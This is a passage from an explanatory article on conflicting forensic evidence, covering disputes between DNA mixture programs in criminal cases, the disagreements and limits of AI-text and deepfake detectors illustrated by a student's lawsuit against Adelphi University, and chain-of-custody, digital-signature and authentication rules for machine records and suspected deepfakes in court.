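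The same letter contains some of the best evidence for Thompson's view, because changing one assumption that the analyst has to supply changed the answer more than 6,000-fold. When its authors assumed three contributors instead of two, still at 25 rfu, the odds fell from 125,000 to 1 to 20 to 1. They see nothing in the profile to suggest a third person, and a method that allows for either two or three contributors gave about 17,000 to 1.

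Thompson and Cybergenetics, the company he criticised, both favour rerunning STRmix. Cybergenetics' *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024) says courts should receive STRmix results over a range of thresholds. An expert can do these reruns without the program's source code, and a court that learns a result varies between 14 to 1 and 30 million to 1 has good reason to treat any single figure with caution. But Kalafut and his co-authors are right that reruns can't identify the correct figure, because nobody knows who touched the bag. Even two programs whose results converge at 10 rfu could both be treating the same noise as DNA.

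### What happened in *People v. Hillary*?

People often cite *People v. Hillary*, a New York murder case, as an example of two DNA programs in conflict. Somebody strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in his home in Potsdam in October 2011. The police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother. They collected dozens of DNA samples, and the state police laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample it could compare except scrapings from under the boy's fingernails, which contained too little information to include or exclude him.

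The trial judge, Catena (2016), records in *Decision & Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* that the laboratory sent its data to Cybergenetics in 2013, that TrueAllele's results were inconclusive, and that after Hillary's indictment in 2014, the prosecution had the laboratory's data sent to New Zealand for analysis with STRmix. According to STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, Buckleton reported a likelihood ratio of 526,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed, with a lower bound of 335,000.

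So one program gave strong support for inclusion and the other gave no usable support either way. Later accounts have confused these results. Orozco's 2023 master's thesis, *TrueAllele® and STRmix™*, says that STRmix excluded Hillary, when it implicated him. Cybergenetics wrote in 2024 that TrueAllele had excluded him, which goes further than the inconclusive result in Catena's ruling. Kalafut and his co-authors quote a 2014 e-mail in which Perlin described several computer runs. In the best run, the evidence for and against a match with Hillary was roughly balanced, and most of the others leaned against a match.

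The threshold also mattered in the New York case. According to STRmix's account, at the police laboratory's threshold of 50 rfu, eleven alleles corresponded to Hillary and none was left unexplained. In *STRmix v. Buckleton*, a memo written before the ruling, Perlin (2016) replied that there were peaks between 30 and 50 rfu that could not have come from Hillary, and that STRmix would exclude him at 30. Both statements can be true, since a threshold of 50 removes the peaks Perlin relied on. But his memo gives no likelihood ratio for the lower threshold, and he had a commercial interest in the answer. If Perlin was right, the high threshold completely hid evidence that helped the defendant, whereas in the California case it only weakened such evidence.

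Catena excluded the STRmix result in August 2016 without deciding which program was right. He accepted that scientists generally regard STRmix as reliable, and held that doubts about how it handles very small contributions affect the weight of its results. He excluded the result because the police laboratory had never validated STRmix on its own data. Buckleton had therefore borrowed some settings from other laboratories, which he conceded was not best practice. Buckleton had also set the drop-in rate to zero, and Catena noted that a higher rate would have helped Hillary. The prosecution asked Catena to reconsider, complaining that it had had no chance to present evidence about the missing validation. In *Decision and Order Renew and Reargue DNA* (2016), Catena answered that he had questioned the prosecutors directly about it. The trial went ahead without the DNA statistics and ended in an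 acquittal.

### Tests on mixtures with known contributors

Researchers can check the programs properly only on mixtures whose contributors they know. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Riman, Iyer and Vallone ran 428 such mixtures of two, three or four people from a public collection through both STRmix and EuroForMix (*Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, 2021). Both programs received the same peaks, the correct number of contributors and the same allele frequencies. The researchers made 1,257 comparisons with people who had contributed and 1,257 with people who had not.

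Overall, the two programs were about equally good at telling contributors from non-contributors. On individual samples they often disagreed:

| People in mixture | Ratios at least 1,000-fold apart, true contributors | Same verbal category, true contributors | Same verbal category, non-contributors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 9.8% | 96% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 89% | 27% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 87% | 8% |

The verbal categories are the phrases that American laboratories use in court, such as "limited support" and "very strong support". Thousand-fold gaps were most common in two-person mixtures, but they seldom changed the category there, because ratios of 10^15 and 10^18 both count as very strong. When the evidence is weak, the same gap can mean that one program finds almost no support and the other gives a strongly incriminating result.

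The programs also erred in different directions. STRmix gave 26 true contributors a ratio below 1, against 6 for EuroForMix. EuroForMix gave 209 non-contributors a ratio above 1, against 17 for STRmix, although none of these false ratios exceeded 587. Under each hypothesis, EuroForMix separately looks for the best-fitting values of quantities such as each person's share of the DNA. It therefore evaluates an innocent suspect using the values that best fit him into the mixture, and his ratio is often near 1 where STRmix gives a much lower one.

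Several of the largest conflicts had ordinary technical causes. In one two-person mixture, EuroForMix treated a stutter peak as an allele because the 2021 study used a version that did not model that kind of stutter. The peak reduced the ratio at one locus to 0.001 for a true contributor. When the researchers deleted the peak, the ratio rose to 16. In two other mixtures, STRmix gave true contributors a ratio of zero because its random search had missed the right combination of genotypes at a single locus. Longer runs on the same data produced ratios of about 10^25 and 10^20.

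*Population Genetic Issues for Forensic DNA Profiles* (Weir, Buckleton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a critique by STRmix's developers, which holds that some of the study's technical faults make its data "valueless". The NIST researchers acknowledged the stutter problem and reran the affected samples. The exact rates come from old versions of both programs and shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the individual examples still show how a single peak or an incomplete search can distort a result.

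*A tale of two PG systems* (2024) is a more recent comparison of TrueAllele and STRmix, the two programs in the California case. Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins, of Virginia's state forensic laboratory, ran 48 mock casework mixtures through both programs and made 152 comparisons. The programs reached the same conclusion (support, no support or inconclusive) in about 91% of them. In 12 of the 14 exceptions, one program was inconclusive and the other was not. In the other two, or 1.3% of all comparisons, the programs contradicted each other outright. Their results matched much less closely for people who had left under 100 picograms of DNA, roughly the amount in 16 cells. When the researchers reran seven of the 14 disputed mixtures in STRmix at 10 rfu, its results for these contributors moved closer to TrueAllele's.

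Orozco found a similar pattern in 36 mixtures from a Californian laboratory. Neither program wrongly included anyone. In the faintest mixture, TrueAllele identified three of the four contributors, while STRmix was inconclusive about all of them. This supports Perlin's claim that his program can extract more from faint samples, but it is only one mixture, and the data came from the laboratory's validation of TrueAllele.

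With some samples, a laboratory can avoid the problem by separating the contributors' cells before copying any DNA. Zhu, Mao and Zhang (2026), in *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, describe laboratory tests on mixtures in which one person had left 50 times as much DNA as the other. The usual analysis gave likelihood ratios of 10 to 100 for the minor contributor. When researchers picked out groups of two to five cells and analysed each group separately with STRmix or EuroForMix, the ratio rose to about 10^11. The method needs well-preserved cells, which faint traces on a much-handled plastic bag often lack.

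## What happens when AI detectors disagree about whether a text, image or recording is genuine?

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay for a world civilisation course. Turnitin, a service that many universities use to check student work, gave the essay an AI score of 100%. Newby's parents ran it through ZeroGPT and Grammarly's detector, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it.

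Unlike the DNA programs, which start from the same biology, AI detectors have no shared theory. Some measure how predictable a text is, while others learn to recognise whatever separated genuine from synthetic examples in their developer's training data.

### How text detectors work

To measure predictability, a detector runs the text through a language model, which assigns each word a probability given the words before it. The usual summary is perplexity:

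perplexity = exp(−average of log P(word | preceding words))

A perplexity of 8 means the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely options. Language models tend to produce probable words, so their text usually has low perplexity. A lot of careful human prose does too, particularly in academic fields with many set phrases.

Binoculars, an open-source detector, tries to correct for this with a second language model. It divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by the logarithm of its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) used a threshold of 0.85, below which Binoculars flags the text. Suppose two essays have a log-perplexity of 2.0, but one has a log-cross-perplexity of 2.5 and the other 2.1. Their ratios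 are 0.80 and 0.95, so Binoculars flags only the first, whereas a detector based on perplexity alone would treat them alike.

Developers train a classifier on large collections of text labelled as human or AI, and it learns patterns that distinguish them. Pangram, a commercial classifier, splits a text into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a verdict. Classifiers can also learn patterns their developers didn't intend. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that the false positives of Pangram's open version clustered on particular websites, which suggests that it was reacting to page templates rather than to the writing. They also note that detectors are weakest on short texts, so a detector given only an introduction may well reach a different verdict from one given the whole essay.

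### What happens when several detectors check the same text?

Research detectors can disagree almost completely. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, each in its original form and after a human editor had corrected it. (Jeong works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.) Practically any AI flag on a document from 2018 to 2022 must be wrong. On the originals from those years, false-positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a test based on word ranks, so those two detectors contradicted each other on essentially every document. A 100% rate mainly shows that a tool's default threshold was useless for this kind of writing.

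The human editing cut the false-positive rate of a classifier called MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on word probabilities, from 25.2% to 31.6%. The authors and the content stayed the same, so the editing caused both changes.

Commercial detectors can do much better on genuine text. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract and write a new one from the article. They ran all the texts through Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, with a threshold of 0.50 for both. Then they put the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and tested them again.

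| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–25 abstracts polished by Gemini | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| 2023–25 abstracts written by Gemini from the article | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All Gemini versions, 2023–25, after the humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The flags on recent originals may be correct, since nobody knows which of those authors used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry ones. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or the detector may react to the style of the humanities.

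Pangram and GPTZero differed most on the polished abstracts, where they must have disagreed at least 32% of the time. The gap exists because GPTZero is less sensitive to this sort of rewriting, not because of the thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of abstracts flagged only from 85% to 80% for Pangram and from 49% to 48% for GPTZero, so GPTZero would have cleared about half of them at any threshold in that range.

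Karr and colleagues describe the flags on polished abstracts as a false-positive risk, since many universities allow some AI editing. That label is debatable, because Gemini had rewritten the wording and the prompt asked for more than grammar corrections. The detectors were right that an AI had shaped the text, but their flags don't show whether the student broke a rule or whose ideas the text contains.

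The detectors missed almost all of the humanized text and agreed with each other less. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.54 to 0.22 for the recent abstracts. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) describes a smaller test from March 2025 that ran 49 samples of text from the Chinese model DeepSeek through a paraphraser's "humanize" mode. GPTZero was 52% accurate on the paraphrased text, QuillBot 58% and CopyLeaks 71%.

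How often a second detector contradicts the first depends heavily on the first one's result. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human (22%), but only 10 of the second group AI-generated (2%). The comparison doesn't show which detector was right, but it does show that someone whose writing Pangram flags has a fair chance of finding another detector that labels it human, and the chance rises with each detector they try. A panel should therefore ask each side for all the detector results it obtained, including the unhelpful ones.

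The two detectors that Newby's parents used don't always agree with each other. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), researchers ran Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT on 36 student texts and got scores that differed by 26 percentage points on average, and by 80 points in one case. They stopped relying on both tools and turned to an expert, who judged one text to be largely AI-written, and the student admitted that it was.

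### Does agreement between detectors count double?

Flags from two detectors are much stronger evidence than a flag from one if the detectors make unrelated errors. Visokay and colleagues tested this on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, using Binoculars and the open version of Pangram. The two detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so their errors on human text look unrelated. Their misses on AI text were moderately correlated, at about 0.2 to 0.3. If a student submits clearances from two detectors, the second therefore adds less evidence than it would if the misses were independent.

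A second detector from the same company may add even less evidence. The commercial version of Pangram's detector tended to miss the same AI texts as the open version, so Visokay and colleagues left it out of their estimates to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The two versions differed much more on human text. In a sample of 20,100 old web pages, the open version flagged 1,593 and the commercial version flagged 2.

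The same study shows that a threshold can be unreliable outside the data used to set it. The researchers set the open version's threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a standard test set. On web pages from before 2022, the detector flagged 4.5% of those entirely in English and 28.5% of bilingual ones.

A user can also shift the threshold by choosing which labels to count as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examined university application essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false-positive rate was very low when only a firm "AI" label counted, but rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence.

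### Images, video and speech

Most deepfake detectors are classifiers trained on genuine and synthetic media. Many image generators enlarge a coarse internal version of the picture, which can leave regular patterns in its fine detail, and some detectors search for these patterns. Others test how closely a generator can reconstruct the image. These methods suit wholly synthetic pictures. If someone has used AI to alter one corner of a real photograph, a detector that scores the whole picture may well classify it as genuine because most of it is authentic.

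In Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues' *VendorBench-100* (2026), 36 detectors and general AI models each judged the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real. The images were deliberately difficult, and most were small and heavily compressed. The five commercial detectors gave these results:

| Detector | Fakes missed | Real images flagged | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural Defend | 1% | 3 of 21 | 0.98 |
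| Reality Defender | 16% | 2 of 21 | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | 65% | 0 of 21 | 0.92 |
| Hive | 70% | 0 of 21 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 75% | 0 of 21 | 0.70 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. By AUC, TruthScan was slightly better than Reality Defender, yet it missed about four times as many fakes because most of its scores for fakes were below the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would have removed much of the conflict between the two. It would have helped less with Sightengine, because its scores separated real from fake less well. Neural Defend and Sightengine must have contradicted each other on at least 57 of the 79 fakes.

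The clean records in the table are weak evidence because they rest on only 21 real images. A detector that wrongly flags 13% of real images would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 21. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), a separate audit of five image detectors, found that the tools labelled 13% of authentic images AI-generated overall, and that one did so for 40%.

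Video detectors can fail in opposite ways on the same clips. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tested detectors on real and AI-manipulated videos. FIRE labelled every clip fake, while WaveRep correctly labelled 99.5% of the real clips but caught only 12% of the fakes. With each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, WaveRep caught 14% of the fakes, and seven other detectors each caught less than 2%.

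Detectors are less accurate on material from actual use than on laboratory material. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Open-source detectors that had been almost perfect on older test sets did little better than guessing. The best commercial detectors reached an accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images, but these figures are for December 2024 versions and shouldn't be applied to current ones. Even after the researchers retrained open-source audio detectors on part of the collection, background music lowered the detectors' accuracy by 18 percentage points, mostly because they missed more fakes.

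Compression can make a genuine recording seem fake to a detector. Phone networks and messaging apps discard part of the sound, and according to *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), this distorts or erases the subtle cues that detectors learn from studio-quality audio. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) examined three speech detectors and found that they mostly relied on different cues, one of which was unusually clean silence. But all three gave high fake scores to heavily compressed genuine speech. Three detectors could therefore agree that a genuine voice message sent through an app is fake.

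Some companies embed an inaudible watermark in the synthetic speech they generate, so a detector trained on that speech may learn to treat the watermark itself as a sign of fakery. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) reports that adding one such watermark to 100 genuine English recordings raised a commercial detector's false-positive rate from about 4% to 13%.

### What did the court decide in Newby's case?

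Newby's professor gave the essay a zero and reported him. Adelphi found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His parents learned that a second offence could mean expulsion, and in July 2025 he sued the university. In January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record.

A New York court that reviews a private university's discipline decides only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) therefore did not need to decide who wrote Orion Newby's essay or which detector was right. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not used AI to cheat, but the ruling contains no such finding.

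Marber relied first on an e-mail from the professor to Newby. The professor wrote that he had expected the integrity officer's team to reach its own decision, and he advised Newby to reply that the essay was not written with AI. Marber held that the e-mail undermined the charge. She also found that Adelphi had denied Newby the adviser its code of conduct promised, and that the officer who found him responsible had also handled his appeal.

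One further ground for the ruling involved the detectors. Adelphi's code required a finding to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information, and the integrity officer had failed to consider the two results of 0%. The ruling therefore supports a student's right to have contrary detector results considered. It doesn't require those results to prevail, and it comes from a trial-level court.

### How has England's student ombudsman handled such cases?

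The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints in England and Wales. In one case it published in July 2025, a university had called an international student to an oral examination after Turnitin reported a high percentage of AI-generated content. A panel then recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed only that the student had looked up synonyms on Google. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) explains that the university hadn't asked for drafts, though its own procedures required it, or considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and recommended a fresh decision, but accepted a separate finding that someone else had given the student too much help.

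Aformeziem (2026) argues in *Catching the wrong students* that a substantial body of research shows this unreliability. Park and colleagues found more mixed results. Of the 13 detectors they tested, some flagged nearly all writing by non-native speakers and others flagged almost none. A panel therefore needs evidence about the particular detector it used, and Park and colleagues did not test Turnitin.

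Another complaint came from an autistic student whose essay a detector had flagged. The software had also flagged an earlier essay by the student, and the university had agreed that the student hadn't used AI to write that one. If a detector reacts to somebody's habitual style, a second flag may only repeat the first error. The OIA upheld the complaint because the panel hadn't properly considered the student's planning notes and had compared the essay with other work without showing the student all of that work. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

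### A reason to ask, or proof?

A flag from a good detector is a sound reason to ask questions. In a test by Karr and colleagues, Pangram caught 97% of the abstracts that Gemini had written from the article and wrongly flagged none of the 306 originals from 2013–15. The true rate of wrong flags could still be up to about 1%, in which case a flag would be roughly 100 times as likely for an AI-written abstract as for an original, and a lower rate would make that likelihood ratio higher. If one essay in 20 were wholly AI-written, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise the probability that an essay was AI-written from 5% to 84%.

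On those numbers, a flag alone would be enough for a university that requires only that misconduct be more likely than not. But the numbers come from published abstracts, and the detector may err far more often on a student's essay, as Pangram's open version did on the bilingual web pages. A flag also doesn't show whether the student had AI write the essay or improve the English. And the student can't retrace how the detector reached its score to find a mistake.

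A clearance is harder to interpret because its value depends on whether someone used a humanizer. Pangram cleared only about 3% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article, so a clearance is good evidence of human wording if nobody has used one. After a humanizer was applied, Pangram cleared more than 96% of the AI versions, nearly the same share as for genuine text, so a clearance then means almost nothing. Newby's two results of 0% deserved consideration, but they couldn't have proved that he wrote the essay.

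The New York Times' *These tools can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* concludes that detectors for images and video can help confirm a suspicion but aren't accurate enough to give complete confidence.

Better evidence usually comes from how the student worked. OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university and recommends asking for notes and drafts, examining file metadata, questioning the student, and comparing the essay with earlier work that the student has had a chance to discuss. Karr and colleagues add revision histories, which can show whether a text grew over days or was pasted in all at once. A determined cheat can retype AI text slowly, but that takes more effort than running a humanizer. In Newby's case, a tutor from a university support programme had helped him with the essay and was also a potential witness.

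Questioning a student can settle a case, but it can also mislead. One student told the examiners in a viva that AI had helped to write the dissertation, and the OIA rejected the student's later complaint. Another student did badly in a viva held long after submission. That viva had tested knowledge of the subject but not how the student had done the work, and the OIA decided that it was not enough on its own.

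Sometimes a student's own documents conflict. A postgraduate's essay contained references that didn't exist, which the university took as a strong sign of AI use. The student blamed careless note-taking and produced the real sources and earlier drafts. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) was concerned that the university hadn't explained why this evidence didn't persuade it, and the university agreed to reconsider. Fake references are hard to explain innocently, but drafts could support such an explanation if they show where each reference came from.

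For a disputed image or recording, the best evidence is often the original, or a signed record of where the file came from. Chandra and colleagues labelled their collection by searching for earlier copies of an image, comparing clips with full-length recordings and consulting professional fact-checkers. When a second person checked a sample, the two labellers disagreed about real versus fake in at most 2.1% of cases, but more often about whether an item was too uncertain to label. Audio was a particular problem because a skilled human impersonator can sound like a synthetic voice. When the researchers couldn't trace the source of a recording, they called it fake only if they could hear signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it.

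## What does a chain of custody prove about a machine's record?

A chain of custody can show that a record hasn't changed since somebody secured it, but not that the machine measured correctly. Suppose a roadside camera records a car at 74 km/h, signs the file digitally and sends it to the police. The table traces this record to the courtroom.

| Stage | What happens | What might go wrong | Would checking the signature reveal it? |
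|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The radar measures a speed and the camera takes a photograph | The radar picks up a car in the next lane | No |
| Timestamp | The camera adds the time from its own clock | The clock is two minutes slow | No |
| Signature | The camera signs the file | A software fault changes the speed just before signing | No |
| Transfer | The file goes to a police server | The connection drops part of the file | Yes |
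| Storage | The police keep the file for months | An employee edits the speed | Yes |
| Processing | Software crops the photograph and reads the plate | The software misreads a character | No |
| Export | A clerk prints the speed and the photograph | The printout shows the wrong speed | Only if someone compares it with the signed file |

The signature depends on a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. They begin 6b86b273 for a file containing only the digit 1 and d4735e3a for a file containing only the digit 2. Changing one digit of a recorded speed would likewise produce a very different hash. SHA-256 is designed to prevent anyone from constructing a second file with the same hash, so an examiner who recomputes the hash months later and gets the same 64 characters can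 be confident that the file is unchanged.

A hash stored beside the file gives little protection, because somebody who edits the speed can also replace the hash. A digital signature makes this much harder. The camera signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger would need the secret key to sign an altered file.

An intact record can still contain a wrong reading. The English cameras that applied out-of-date speed limits could have put a valid signature on every wrong file. A failed check doesn't prove that a reading was wrong, either. Messaging apps often compress videos, so a clip a driver sends through one may no longer match the original's hash even though nobody tampered with it. Custody also covers only data that somebody saved, a limit central to German disputes over speed-measuring devices that discard their sensor values.

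ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, gives guidance on identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. At a minimum, the custody record should give the item a unique identifier and list who accessed it, when and where, and who took it out of storage and why. If a handler can't avoid changing the data, the record should name that person and explain the change. Examiners should document their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work. The standard doesn't cover the accuracy of the original sensor.

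American guidance is similar. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an organisation of forensic practitioners, advises examiners to block writes to the original device while they copy it, and to compare hashes afterwards. For video recorders, it recommends exporting the original file format and noting how far the recorder's clock is from the true time. The clock error is especially useful when two machines conflict, because investigators need it to line up the two records. NIST's 2022 guide for evidence handlers also relies on hashes to detect changes in stored files.

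### What do the US rules on authentication require?

Federal courts ask for less than these standards do. Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. Three provisions matter most for machine records:

| Rule | What the party must provide | What this doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence, usually from a witness, that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result | That the disputed reading was correct |
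| 902(13) | A qualified person's certificate that makes the same showing in writing | That the information in the record is true, or who entered it |
| 902(14) | A qualified person's certificate that a copy matches the original, usually because the hashes are identical | That the original was accurate or genuine |

The two certificates, which date from 2017, save the expense of bringing a technician to court. A party using one must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record. In the drafting committee's example, a certificate establishes that a spreadsheet came from a particular computer, but the opponent can still argue that its contents are unreliable. A Rule 902(14) certificate for a fake video on somebody's phone could also be truthful, because it would confirm only that the copy matched the file on the phone.

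The words "accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) nevertheless suggest a test of reliability, and the law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for the provision's repeal, arguing that it doesn't belong in a rule about authentication. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the Texas Law Review, examined how federal courts use the provision and found only 19 opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that fitted the study. The party offering the evidence had relied on the provision in just two of them. Thirteen also discussed the simpler route of calling a witness who knows what the item is. The evidence was admissible, or potentially admissible, in 12. Routine uses rarely lead to a written opinion, so these numbers may understate the provision's practical importance.

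Several of the courts did treat authentication as a test of accuracy. A federal court in Mississippi held that the certificates for a UPS truck's movement data were inadequate because they didn't address the system's accuracy. In New York, prosecutors wanted blanket permission to use spreadsheets of encrypted messages, which AI had allegedly helped to decrypt and organise. The judge refused because their certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. But the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a witness's account of using an Apple AirTag to track missing mail, although she didn't know how the device worked internally.

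The essay recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now. The proposed Rule 707 would test the reliability of AI output, but its latest draft doesn't cover ordinary electronic data. Without Rule 901(b)(9), a GPS log might reach a jury with no check on its accuracy.

### How does a driver's phone export compare with an official camera file?

In a well-run camera system, a file's documented history starts at the roadside, when the camera signs it. The police server logs everyone who opens the file, and a separate calibration certificate supports the measurement's accuracy. The documented history of a phone export often starts days later, when the driver realises the data might help. Until then, the person with the strongest motive to alter the data has had sole control of it. The export may also be a spreadsheet or a screenshot, which almost anyone can edit.

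These differences affect how easily a court can rule out tampering, but they don't show which device measured the speed more accurately. The police also control their own file and want to win, so a court should ask both sides for original files and clock information.

A driver can make a phone record more credible, most importantly by keeping the phone and the original data and exporting the whole log instead of a few helpful minutes. The driver can also compute a hash of the export and e-mail it to a lawyer. The e-mail fixes the latest time at which anyone could have changed the data without detection, though it doesn't prove that the data are true. If the driver sends it an hour after the traffic stop, a forger would have had only that hour to invent a log with consistent times, positions and speeds.

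The company behind the app may hold its own copy on a server, where the driver can't easily alter it. In an American federal court, a qualified employee could certify that copy under Rule 902(13). Independent records are better still, as Chrisanna Elser's footage from the tailor's cameras showed.

If the other side seriously disputes a file, an examiner can inspect the phone it came from. Lars Daniel, who has examined digital evidence for more than 16 years, describes how in an article included in the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules. He checks whether a photograph fits with the thousands of others on the device, which app created it, and whether its times and file names form a consistent sequence. If a screenshot shows a threatening message but the phone's message database and backups don't contain it, the screenshot is probably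 fake. Daniel considers inspecting the source device the only consistently reliable method. He does this work for a living, but his reasoning is sound, because a forger would have to alter many records consistently to fool him.

### What can signed metadata show about a photograph?

Some cameras now attach a signed history to each photograph, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The camera records details such as its model and the time, computes a hash of the image, and signs the details and the hash together. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry describing each change.

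A valid signature shows that a device or program with a particular key signed an image and the details recorded with it, and that neither has changed since. It doesn't show that the scene was real. Daniel points out that somebody can photograph an AI-generated image on a monitor, and the camera will record it as a new photograph. The signed time may also be wrong if it comes from the camera's own clock.

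A missing signature is very weak evidence that a photograph is fake. Daniel writes that the vast majority of photographs submitted as evidence carry no provenance data, and many websites and apps strip such data from uploaded pictures. Suppose 2% of genuine photographs have a valid C2PA signature and no fakes do. The probability of finding no signature is then 0.98 for a genuine photograph and 1 for a fake, a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which is practically no evidence. A missing signature would be stronger evidence if someone claimed that the photograph was the untouched original from a camera that signs every picture.

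Old signatures can also lose their value if someone finds a weakness in the mathematics behind them. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting website certificates that depend on an issuing authority's key for P-256, a widely used type of elliptic-curve cryptography. C2PA also permits P-256 signatures. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (Martin, 2026) explains that American agencies had just warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current systems. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard that P-256 was broken, but nobody had confirmed this, and a British official saw no immediate threat. If such a break became practical, a forger could sign a new file and give it an old date. A court would then want proof that the file existed before the break,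 such as a copy or hash that an independent party had kept.

### How did a judge spot the fake videos in *Mendones*?

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California housing case from 2025, the plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two of them with a third video of the witness and concluded that generative AI had produced the two. The person in them spoke in a monotone without normal pauses and used odd words, and her mouth movements didn't match the speech. A picture from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

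Another clue was in the metadata, which listed an iPhone 6 as the device that recorded one of the videos, although the plaintiffs' account required features that only an iPhone 15 or later had. Kolakowski dismissed the whole case as a sanction. She also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to investigate them. Daniel Capra, the law professor who writes the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' memos, called the video one of the worst deepfakes ever. A judge who compares videos by eye would probably miss a more convincing deepfake.

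*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to produce an indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why, and the fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice. It is not known whether the informant used AI.

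Courts also face people who call genuine recordings fake. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who had sued a casino alleged that somebody had inserted speech into police and casino footage, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The police provided a declaration that they had produced the original footage and couldn't add sound or images to it, and the casino provided a forensic analyst's report. The judge watched the footage and rejected the claim. The evidence about custody helped to answer the allegation directly.

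New York's highest court was stricter in February 2026. In *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case, videos appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The court ruled four to three that nobody had properly authenticated them. It was concerned about the technical skills of someone who had held the videos. It gave no weight to the appearance of the real room's furniture in them, because many deepfakes start from real pictures. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that a litigant could now demand an expert merely by alleging a deepfake.

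### What would draft Rule 901(c) change?

Under draft Rule 901(c), a party that calls an item fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated all or part of it. A general claim that deepfakes are easy to make would not be enough. If the challenger met this requirement, the party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

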